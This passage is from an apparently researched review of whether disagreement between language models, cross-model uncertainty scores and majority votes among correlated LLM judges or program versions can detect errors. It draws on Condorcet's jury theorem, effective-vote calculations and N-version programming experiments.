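Gorbett and Jana found that the gap between the two models' accuracies did not predict how well CMP worked on MMLU (correlation 0.12, p = 0.71). They also found that models of similar size from different families worked well together, and therefore suggest that architectural diversity matters more than a stronger verifier. Their results for individual pairs point to another explanation.

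| Pairs of models on MMLU | Number | Mean AUROC of CMP |
|---|---|---|
| Same family, larger verifier | 2 | 0.83 |
| Different families, similar size | 6 | 0.74 |
| Different families, different sizes | 7 | 0.68 |
| Verifier is Qwen-7B or Llama-3-8B (62% to 72% accurate) | 11 | 0.78 |
| Any other verifier (42% to 56% accurate) | 4 | 0.57 |

The verifier's accuracy separates good pairs from bad ones better than model family does. The accuracy gap between the two models obscures this because it also depends on the generator's accuracy. Gemma-270M and Qwen-0.5B differ by 18 points in accuracy, but both do poorly on MMLU, and CMP scored only 0.566 with Qwen as the verifier. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B differ by 6 points, but CMP scored 0.753 with Llama as the verifier.

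The verifier from the same family as the generator also did better in both cases where a direct comparison is possible. Llama-3-8B detected Llama-1B's errors with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.786 for Qwen-7B, even though Qwen-7B is the more accurate model. For Qwen-0.5B's errors, the figures were 0.841 with Qwen-7B and 0.749 with Llama-3-8B. Two small generators are too few to show whether this pattern holds generally, and differences between models clearly matter in some pairs. Qwen-7B scored 0.896 when it checked OLMo-7B but only 0.694 when it checked Llama-3-8B. Because all these models are Transformers, the differences may come from training data or fine-tuning rather than architecture.

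On TriviaQA with a passage, detection tended to be better when the accuracy gap between the two models was larger (correlation 0.63, p = 0.03). The worst result came from Qwen-7B checking Mistral-7B, which had almost the same accuracy. CMP scored 0.421 on this pair, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Gorbett and Jana never tested a verifier less accurate than its generator.

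### Comparing answers across five models

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare written answers instead of probabilities, so their method also works with models that return only text. They sample several answers from the model under test and from an ensemble of other models, convert each answer into an embedding, and measure how similar the embeddings are. If S(own, own) is the average similarity between two of the model's own answers, and S(own, ensemble) the average similarity between one of its answers and one from the ensemble, the scores are:

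self-uncertainty = 1 − S(own, own)

cross-model gap = S(own, own) − S(own, ensemble)

total uncertainty = self-uncertainty + cross-model gap = 1 − S(own, ensemble)

In the paper's terms, these are aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty. Suppose a model repeats one answer, so S(own, own) is 1, and its similarity to the ensemble's answers is 0.4. Its self-uncertainty is 0, which gives no warning, but the gap is 0.6. A second model whose answers vary might have a self-similarity of 0.5 and the same 0.4 similarity to the ensemble's. Its self-uncertainty is 0.5 and its gap is 0.1. Both models have a total uncertainty of 0.6, because self-similarity cancels out of the sum, leaving only a measure of how much a model's answers differ from the ensemble's.

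The ensemble consisted of five models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. To keep the comparison fair, Hamidieh and colleagues computed both measures from ten answers, using ten from one model for self-uncertainty and two from each of the five models for total uncertainty. A larger Llama model judged which answers were correct. The AUROC figures below are averages over the five models.

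| Task | Self-uncertainty | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| WMT16 (German to English translation) | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| XSum (news summaries) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| NQ-open (questions from real users) | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| AmbigQA (questions that may be ambiguous) | 0.72 | 0.75 |
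| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| QASPER (questions about scientific papers) | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.53 | 0.56 |

Total uncertainty was better on average for every task. HotpotQA provides the strongest evidence, since all five models improved and each made many mistakes. The gains on CoQA and translation are less certain because each model answered only 100 questions per task and got over 90% right, so each AUROC depends on fewer than ten wrong answers.

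The cross-model gap was most useful where self-consistency fails. Hamidieh and colleagues pooled all the tasks and selected the 5% of answers with the lowest self-uncertainty. Among these, the gap was significantly larger for wrong answers than for right ones, and this difference shrank as self-uncertainty rose. They point out that some earlier methods consult a second model only when the first seems unsure, so they never check the confident answers, where a second model helps most.

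They argue that the method suits questions with one right answer that models tend to phrase alike, because models then agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. By contrast, a news story has many good summaries, so models can differ without any being wrong. In support, they found that the gap detected errors better on tasks where the models tended to get the same questions right (correlation 0.72, p = 0.03).

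Two tasks fit this explanation less well. The gain on GSM8K was small even though each problem has one right answer, probably because the method compares whole solutions and correct solutions can vary in wording. Total uncertainty also made detection worse for Llama, the most accurate of the five models on GSM8K, lowering its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626. On XSum, the average gain came from models whose self-uncertainty predicted errors poorly. Mistral improved from 0.482 to 0.725, while Llama and Qwen, which started above 0.7, got slightly worse.

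### What a disagreement says about one answer

AUROC measures how well a warning ranks wrong answers above right ones. It doesn't measure how likely a flagged answer is to be wrong, which is what a user wants to know and which also depends on how often the first model is wrong. Suppose the first model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and a second model disagrees with 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Disagreement then flags 120 wrong answers and 80 right ones, so a flagged answer has a 60% chance of being wrong.

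| | Wrong | Right | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model disagrees | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| Second model agrees | 80 | 720 | 10% |

Disagreement triples the chance of error, from 20% to 60%, and agreement halves it. If w is the first model's error rate, and the second model disagrees with a share d_w of wrong answers and d_r of right ones, then:

P(wrong | disagree) = w·d_w / (w·d_w + (1 − w)·d_r)

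P(wrong | agree) = w·(1 − d_w) / (w·(1 − d_w) + (1 − w)·(1 − d_r))

The 80 wrong answers on which the models agree are shared mistakes, so 1 − d_w is the share of the first model's errors that the second repeats. Only this share varies in the next table.

| Errors the second model repeats | Wrong after disagreement | Wrong after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 3% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 43% | 16% |
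| 90% | 20% | 20% |

In the last row, the second model disagrees with 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so its disagreement gives no information about whether an answer is wrong. Since released models often share mistakes, a user who knows only the second model's accuracy can't tell which row applies.

The first model's error rate matters just as much. If it is wrong on only 2% of questions and the second model still disagrees with 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, an answer is wrong 11% of the time after disagreement and 0.9% after agreement. The AUROC is 0.75 with either error rate, but at 2% about eight in nine alarms are false. Checking them may still be worthwhile if mistakes have serious consequences.

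*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes such a check on software translation. The team had already accepted a faulty translation when they tried a second model to save money. The second model behaved differently on one unit of code, which led them to the fault. The paper treats agreement as weak evidence of correctness and disagreement as a strong reason to look further, while noting that two different outputs can both be valid. The example above suggests that an answer both models agree on can be very likely to be right, but mostly because the first model was already reliable.

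### The cost of a second answer

The simplest check is to have the second model answer the question itself and see whether the answers match. Gorbett and Jana compared this check with their own scores, using pairs of models whose accuracies were more than 5 points apart.

| Warning | MMLU | TriviaQA, with passage | TriviaQA, no passage | GSM8K | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMP | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 | Verifier reads the answer |
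| CME | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 | Verifier reads the answer |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 | Verifier reads the answer |
| Verifier's own answer differs | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 | Verifier writes an answer |
| Variety of meaning in ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 | Generator writes ten answers |

Reading an answer is faster than writing one because the verifier can process all of its tokens at once. But MMLU answers were a single letter and TriviaQA answers at most eight tokens, so writing a second answer there adds little time. Reading saves the most time on GSM8K, where solutions ran to as many as 256 tokens, but generating a second answer was far more accurate there than reading the first. A model that works the problem independently isn't influenced by the first model's mistakes, and two wrong solutions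 seldom end in the same number.

Some of that 0.898 comes from verifiers that were much better than their generators. Qwen-7B, which solved 90% of the problems, detected the errors of Llama-1B, which solved 37%, with an AUROC of 0.985. A user who can run Qwen-7B on every problem would do better to use its answers. Among pairs closer in accuracy, Qwen-7B scored 0.916 when checking OLMo-7B (84% accurate), and Llama-3-8B (61%) scored 0.815 when checking Mistral-7B (54%).

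CMP makes more sense for deciding which questions to send to a stronger model. Gorbett and Jana measured how much of the accuracy gap between two models a user recovers by sending the highest-scoring questions to the stronger one, averaged over every possible share of questions sent. By their formula, choosing questions at random would recover 0.50 of the gap. On MMLU, CMP recovered 0.803 and the generator's own entropy recovered 0.546. On GSM8K, where answers are longer, CMP recovered 0.628 and entropy 0.583, so most of CMP's advantage disappeared.

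Hamidieh and colleagues found that, on TriviaQA, comparing one answer from each of five models identified wrong answers better than comparing twenty answers from the model under test. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.84 with the five models and 0.71 with its own twenty answers. Adding a third model to a pair usually helped most. Ensembles made by adding random noise to one model's weights helped less than ensembles of models from different developers.

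Producing ten answers took 392 seconds with five models run one after another on a single graphics processor, compared with 244 seconds with one model. Most of the extra time was spent loading the models. With five processors, the five models would take about 78 seconds.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

No published work tests either method on the leading reasoning models of 2026, which work through a problem at length before answering. In their closest test, Hamidieh and colleagues used two older commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also tested a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, using an ensemble of models with 7 to 9 billion weights each. Total uncertainty still beat self-uncertainty on TriviaQA, so models much smaller than the one under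 test can help.

Asking a second model to judge the answer gave less encouraging results. Chauhan tested judges including Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the small Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.844, ahead of the best methods based on the model's own samples (0.810) or token probabilities (0.791). For GPT-4o, all three kinds of method did worse, and the best judge (0.651) did no better than the other two (0.653 and 0.675). On questions with no known answer, 88% to 93% of the responses from three models were confident fabrications, and no method exceeded an AUROC of 0.59. Chauhan recommends identifying such questions before scoring any answers, so that the system can decline them or look for more information.

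Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, tested the newer models Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Liu had each model solve each problem once, then used their most common answer to choose which of twelve solutions by Qwen3-235B to accept. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, this selected a correct solution 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for Qwen's own majority vote. That was the highest score possible, because none of the twelve solutions to the remaining problems was correct. On 674 olympiad problems, the method scored 72.6%, against 65.4% for Qwen's majority vote. On GPQA, the gain was 2.6 points and not statistically significant.

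Liu also measured how often all the models gave the same wrong answer. This never happened on the competition problems, but it happened on 4.0% of the olympiad problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. Liu attributes the MMLU-Pro rate to the ten-option format, which forces wrong answers to coincide. That may explain the contrast with mathematics, where wrong answers can be any number, but GPQA has only four options, so chance should produce more shared wrong answers there than on MMLU-Pro. The group's accuracy was also suspiciously low, at 37% on GPQA, whereas *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* lists Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone at 74.1%. Something in the set-up probably lowered the models' accuracy, so the rates of shared wrong answers may not apply to their normal use.

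Reasoning may make confident errors more common. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same 8-billion-parameter model with reasoning on and off, which avoids the other differences between reasoning models and ordinary ones. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match. A high probability on the model's answer, which had been a sign that the answer was right, also became a sign that it was wrong. A second model would then be more valuable, provided it did not reach the same mistake through its own reasoning.

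For models that reason before answering, having the second model generate its own answer looks more promising than measuring cross-model perplexity. A verifier that reads an answer in a single pass can't work through the problem, so its score doesn't benefit from the reasoning that makes these models accurate.

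## How many independent opinions a group of models holds

The simplest way to combine several models' answers is to accept the most common one. Developers do this when a panel of models grades another model's work, and engineers have long done it with separately written programs. The value of the vote depends more on how many independent opinions the voters hold than on how many voters there are.

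### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the case for majorities in 1785. Suppose n people (an odd number) vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each person is right with the same probability p, which is above 1/2, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability:

P(majority right) = Σ_{j > n/2} C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j)

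C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j voters from n. If p is above 1/2, the probability that the majority is right rises toward 1 as the group grows. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 90% in a group of nine and 98% in a group of 25. If p is below 1/2, larger groups do worse.

*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) describes results of this kind as the technical core of arguments that democracies tend to decide well. But independence is a demanding condition. It requires that, given the correct answer, one voter's mistake doesn't change the probability that another voter is mistaken. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) point out that real voters violate this condition, and they blame the assumption of independence for the misleading conclusion that large crowds are infallible. They prove a weaker theorem under more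 defensible conditions, in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones.

Differences in difficulty are enough to make the theorem fail, just as they made Eckhardt and Lee's programs fail together. Suppose every voter has an 80% chance of being right on four fifths of the questions, but only a 30% chance on the remaining, misleading fifth. Each voter is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of nine is right on only 80% of questions, instead of the 90% it would reach if all questions were equally difficult. Adding more voters hardly helps, because a large group is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

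### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. Record each of k voters' answers as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. If these records all have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of φ, the share of wrong votes has variance:

σ² · (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

With m independent voters, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives:

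effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Every vote counts in full when φ is 0, and the whole group counts as one voter when φ is 1. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation φ of 0.391 among nine language models, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, five models would provide 1.95 effective votes and a hundred would provide only 2.52. As the group grows, the number of effective votes approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here.

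The three newer judges that Hossain and colleagues tested had an average error correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula they amount to 1.4 independent votes.

### A panel of nine judges

Kohli's models came from seven families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences using MNLI's three labels (follows, contradicts or neither). A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. He chose equal numbers of pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among those people.

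The average judge was right on 67.5% of pairs and the panel on 72.0%. Kohli then simulated independent votes using each judge's pattern of mistakes, and the simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. That is higher than Condorcet's formula would give for two options, because independent judges who err can split their votes between two wrong labels.

The simulation used separate error rates for pairs with low, medium and high human disagreement, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated panels. Using ten levels of disagreement raised the share to 13.5%. Kohli concludes that most of the dependence goes beyond shared difficulty. However, human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard. Pairs at the same level can differ in difficulty for models, so shared difficulty may explain more than 13.5% of the gap.

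All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%. Kohli calculates that if their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on only about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts instead of 9.1%. Unanimity was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the pairs on which the judges disagreed. But someone who treated the nine judges as independent would be far too confident in their unanimous verdicts. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about AI systems that carry out safety research. If their results share errors, combining them as independent evidence could make a dangerous system look safe.

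Kohli repeated the comparison on three other sets of 1,000 items.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent voters (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (same task, other sentences) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing between two explanations) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing the better response) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

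Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the answers left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. On average, the error correlation between judges from the same company was only about 0.05 higher than between judges from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each family had only 1.93 effective votes.

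Kohli also tried giving some judges more weight than others. Weights based on accuracy, or on error rates estimated without the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap to the simulated panel. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. He concludes that the problem is the correlated votes rather than how they are combined. But giving all the weight to the best single judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, which complicates this conclusion. Finding the best judge requires labelled examples, as does weighting judges by accuracy.

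### Whether the judges were really wrong

The most common human answer is a questionable standard when people disagree about a sentence pair. All nine judges missed the reference label on 51 MNLI pairs, and 36 of these came from the third of pairs with the most human disagreement. On 22 of the 51, fewer than half of the annotators chose the reference label. On average, 35% of the annotators gave the panel's "wrong" answer. If the models share a reasonable reading that most people reject, the calculation counts nine correlated errors where there may be none.

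This can't easily explain the whole result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. The figure was even lower on RewardBench, whose labels don't come from a poll of annotators. But wrong labels could inflate the correlation on RewardBench, as they could for Hossain and colleagues' judges, so the pairs with clear human agreement are better evidence against this explanation, although there are few of them.

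Kohli estimates that groups of human annotators have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models have. He calculated this by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred for each item, treating the annotators as interchangeable. But the comparison favours the annotators, because the reference label is their most common answer. When most annotators make the same mistake, it is counted as the correct answer and the models that avoid it are marked wrong. A fair comparison would need answers established independently of both groups.

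### Close votes

The effective number of votes doesn't determine how often a majority vote is right. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 yes/no questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on 10. The correlation between any two models' errors is 0.375, which gives about 1.7 effective votes. The majority is wrong on 10 questions if all three models miss the same 10, but on 30 if no question is missed by all three.

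| How mistakes overlap | No model wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All three wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models err alone or all together | 60 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Models always err in pairs | 70 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |

Voting halves a single model's error rate in the first row and raises it from 20% to 30% in the second. The correlation is an average over pairs of models, while the result of a vote depends on how many models are wrong on the same question.

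In a practical case from *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (Shu, 2026), the average did not reflect an improvement. Seven models judged whether 3,241 programs written by other models were correct. Shu then replaced one randomly chosen judge's vote with the result of running about a fifth of the available tests on the program. The panel's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%, but the effective number of votes barely changed (from 2.61 to 2.57, within the margin of error).

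Changing one vote can't overturn a majority of 5–2 or more, so the whole gain came from the 16% of programs on which the judges had split 4–3. Accuracy on these rose by 11.2 percentage points. Shu therefore recommends reporting how an extra opinion affects close votes alongside any average measure of independence. A panel could also save effort by consulting the extra source only when the vote is close.

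The average did not reflect the improvement for a simpler reason. The effective number of votes does not depend on accuracy, so nine people tossing coins have nine effective votes. The tests were more accurate than the average judge, giving the right verdict on 87.6% of programs against 73.7%, but they were no more independent, because their errors were about as correlated with the judges' errors (0.31) as the judges' errors were with each other (0.28).

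Independence would still have helped in close votes. Shu simulated test results with the same overall accuracy as the real tests but with errors scattered at random across the programs. The simulated results raised accuracy on close votes by 14.6 points on average, compared with 11.2 for the real tests, whose errors were more common on the programs that divided the judges.

Close votes accounted for only 199 of the panel's 569 wrong verdicts. The other 370 had majorities of at least 5–2, which no single extra opinion could have reversed. Even when the tests always replaced a vote from the majority side, so that their result settled every close case, the panel scored only 85.6%, below the 87.2% that the best judge scored alone. Shu defined a correct program as one that passed the full set of tests, so a partial set could never reject a correct program, an advantage that a second language model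 would lack.

### A vote among fifteen models

When models favour the same wrong answer, a larger panel can still give that answer a clear majority. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that answered incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The most common answer among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the 305 multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 90.5%.

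The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so the paper's conclusion that voting does not help is true only in comparison with the strongest models. The average model scored 74.6%, and someone who didn't know which models were good at Colombian law would have done better to take the vote than to pick a model at random. The comparison with Gemini also partly reflects the weaker voters, two of which scored below 60%.

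At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions (1 − 0.75¹⁵). The 98.4% figure is therefore weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the group "knows" the answers but can't identify them by voting.

Some of the shared failures also came from the questions themselves. All the models missed five questions, including one that depended on a document they had not received and another that depended on a contested legal doctrine. Such cases are few, but they mean that not all the shared errors reflect common misconceptions about the law.

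### Programs written by people and by AI agents

Software allows a stricter test of independence, because researchers can run programs on many inputs and compare every output with a reference. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, wrote the missile-launch program from the same specification. They agreed not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs. A crash or a single wrong output counted as a failure.

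Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. The test statistic implies that if failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed on only about 126 inputs. Programs from the two universities also failed on the same inputs, so taking the same class can't explain all of the shared failures.

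Some of these failures had the same cause. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, a program could measure the angle at one of them and see whether it was 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed on every input where the second did.

Different mistakes could also make programs fail on the same inputs. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* explains that many faults behind the joint failures looked unrelated and sometimes occurred in different parts of the programs. The paper was a response to critics led by Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming and blamed the result on careless development. Knight and Leveson pointed to a later NASA experiment that also rejected the hypothesis of independent failures,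 even though its 20 programs were developed by a method close to the one their critics favoured.

They never concluded that voting was useless. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) used the 1986 data to calculate how every possible group of three programs would have performed by majority vote. The table compares that result with the result of the 2026 repeat by Ron and colleagues, who replaced the students with AI coding agents. A group of three fails when at least two of its programs fail on the same input. The last row is calculated from the programs' individual failure rates.

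| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected if failures were independent | 126 | 115 |
| Average failures per million, one program | 698 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, vote of three | 37 | 131 |
| Vote of three, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

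Voting reduced the students' failures by a factor of 19 and the agents' by a factor of 3. Both reductions are far smaller than they would have been if the programs had failed independently. Voting still helped because it corrects any failure that only one program makes, even if the programs often fail together on other inputs.

The agents' programs had fewer joint failures than the students' programs, yet voting helped them less, probably because many of them failed on exactly the same inputs, mainly due to the mistake about the smallest enclosing circle. Eighteen programs each failed between 100 and 1,000 times, and no group of three failed more than 419 times. If those 18 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, every group containing at least two of them would fail 419 times. There are 5,406 such groups among the 17,296 groups of three, so the average over all groups would be 5,406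 × 419 / 17,296, or 131, which matches the observed figure.

A single bad program accounts for much of the agents' improvement from voting. It failed 10,469 times, more than the other 47 programs combined, and the other two members of a group could usually outvote it. Without that program, single programs would average 173 failures and, if the 18 programs did fail on the same inputs, groups of three would average about 136. Voting would then prevent only about a fifth of failures. The students' results depended less on their worst program. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it, voting still reduced failures by a factor of 11, from 354 per million to 32.

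### When voting is worth the cost

The broader study by Nogueira and colleagues gives a better idea of what voting usually adds. Single programs passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. Groups of three achieved 43% of the gain possible with independent failures, so even full independence would have raised them only to roughly 93%.

The choice of models made a large difference. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three and 69% in groups of five. For one pair of weak models, voting among five programs did worse than the average single program. Changing the programming language had a smaller effect than changing the model, and changing the prompt had almost none.

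Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the task depended on how values were arranged in it. Counting which tests fail together can therefore miss a shared misunderstanding that shows up differently in each program.

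No combination of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 97%, while GPT-OSS alone reached 98%. Results were similar for the judge panels and the Colombian law test, where voting did better than the average member but little or no better than the best one. Voting is therefore most useful when nobody knows which member is best. Six of the students' programs never failed in a million runs, and any of them would have been at least as good as a vote, but nobody could have picked them out using the acceptance tests, because all 27 programs had passed.

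The software engineer Les Hatton argued in 1997 that voting could justify its cost even if the programs did not fail independently. He thought three programs of ordinary quality could be more reliable than one that received all the effort, and that the advantage would grow as programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues found some support for this in the 1986 data. When they removed the least reliable programs one by one, the benefit of voting fell from a factor of 19 to a factor of 7, then rose as high as 92.

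By contrast, in another experiment with 20 programs running under six simulated conditions, the more reliable programs generally gained less from voting. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 64 in a condition where single programs failed on 0.64% of inputs, but only by a factor of 2 where they failed on 0.004%. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to predict which pattern will hold in a particular case. A large gain from voting among today's models therefore doesn't guarantee a similar gain among more accurate ones, and developers would have to measure again how often the new models fail together.

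## Whether disagreement marks a brittle heuristic or something else

A second model's disagreement can be a sign that an answer is wrong, but detecting wrong answers is different from detecting fragile ones. In the toy example, the topic model's label for a favourable film review is fragile but right, so the sentiment model agrees with it and the fragility goes unnoticed. Whenever a question has one right answer, a second model can disagree with a fragile but right answer only by being wrong. Comparing answers to the original question can therefore expose a brittle heuristic only where it has already caused a mistake. Finding fragile answers that are right requires changing the question.

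### Other reasons why models disagree

Models also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with heuristics, and each calls for a different test.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | Ask each model the same question several times | One model's answers vary as much as different models' answers do |
| Ambiguous wording | Rewrite the question so that it has only one reading | The models now agree |
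| Missing knowledge | Ask separately for the facts the answer needs, then supply them | The model doesn't know a fact, and succeeds once it has it |
| Unequal ability | Compare easy and hard questions, with and without the suspected cue | Errors follow difficulty, whether or not the cue is present |
| Brittle heuristic | Change the cue but not the right answer, or the reverse | The answer follows the cue |

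One answer per model isn't enough to distinguish noise from a real difference. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum and asked each model three times per dispute who was to blame. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of disputes, and DeepSeek V3 in 86.6%. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) computes three standard deviations for each question: across ten runs of one prompt, across 30 wordings, and across different models' average answers. If the spread between models is no larger than the other two, it is weak evidence that the models really differ.

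When models give scores, some may be consistently stricter than others. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares scores from seven models, real differences between the texts accounted for only 34.4% of the variation. The rest came from constant differences between models and from their differing reactions to particular texts.

Disagreement between models can be a poor sign of error when a question is ambiguous. *One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) cites earlier work in which uncertainty measures that compare several models did little better than chance at predicting errors on such questions.

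To test whether models' errors come from missing knowledge, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists except for one decisive fact. For example, a description of a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" fits Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. Eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37.2% of cases. In many of these cases, the model gave the decisive fact correctly when asked for it separately, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the error. A shortcut may not explain it either, because a weak model may know two facts and fail to combine them.

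Unequal ability is the hardest cause to rule out. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) points out that disagreement depends mechanically on difficulty. If a share μ of the models solve a problem, the variance of their results is μ(1 − μ), which is largest when half succeed and zero when all succeed or all fail. Disagreement therefore rises and then falls as problems get harder, even if no model uses a shortcut.

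One way to separate a lack of ability from reliance on a heuristic is to make a question easier while keeping its familiar wording. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes "unpuzzles", which are well-known puzzles with the difficulty removed. Models often gave the answer to the original puzzle anyway. All of them did better when the same easy problem appeared in an unfamiliar setting, so the familiar wording caused many of the failures.

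### Testing an answer by changing the question

A model that reasons should keep its answer when a question is reworded, its options are reordered or an irrelevant detail is added, and should change its answer when the question has new numbers or a new condition. A model has to pass both kinds of test, as *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) explains. A model that has memorised an answer may fail both, by repeating the answer after the meaning changes and losing it when only the wording changes.

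Average accuracy can hide the effects of rewording. *SecJev* (2026) reworded 1,400 questions for four sizes of a model that makes security decisions. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point at every size, but between 15 and 38 answers changed from right to wrong. The paper also counts how often the model answers both versions correctly, because a model can be stable by repeating the same mistake. The effect can be larger in general-purpose models. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors lowered the average accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 78.6% to 74.4%.

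Changing the substance of a problem can reveal a memorised method. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) altered 279 difficult mathematics problems so that the usual technique no longer worked. Every model tested did worse, and many errors came from applying the old technique anyway. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence that the test works than of how reliable current models are.

The most specific test uses cases in which a suspected shortcut and the correct rule give different answers. Yang and colleagues created such cases by breaking the link between their planted cue and the right answer. The share of the model's answers that matched the cue showed which rule it followed, whereas low accuracy alone could have meant that it was guessing.

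Failing one of the other tests is weaker evidence of a brittle heuristic. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that models changed their answers more often on harder mathematics problems, with rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.59 across models and two datasets. Some instability therefore only shows that a model is near the limit of its ability. A fair test compares the effect of editing the suspected cue with the effect of equally large edits elsewhere in the same question.

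### Four combinations of agreement and fragility

In February 2026, a riddle-like question spread on social media about whether someone who wants their car washed should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that the person who posted the question had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four recommended walking. A useful companion question is whether to walk or drive there to buy a gift card, where walking is sensible.

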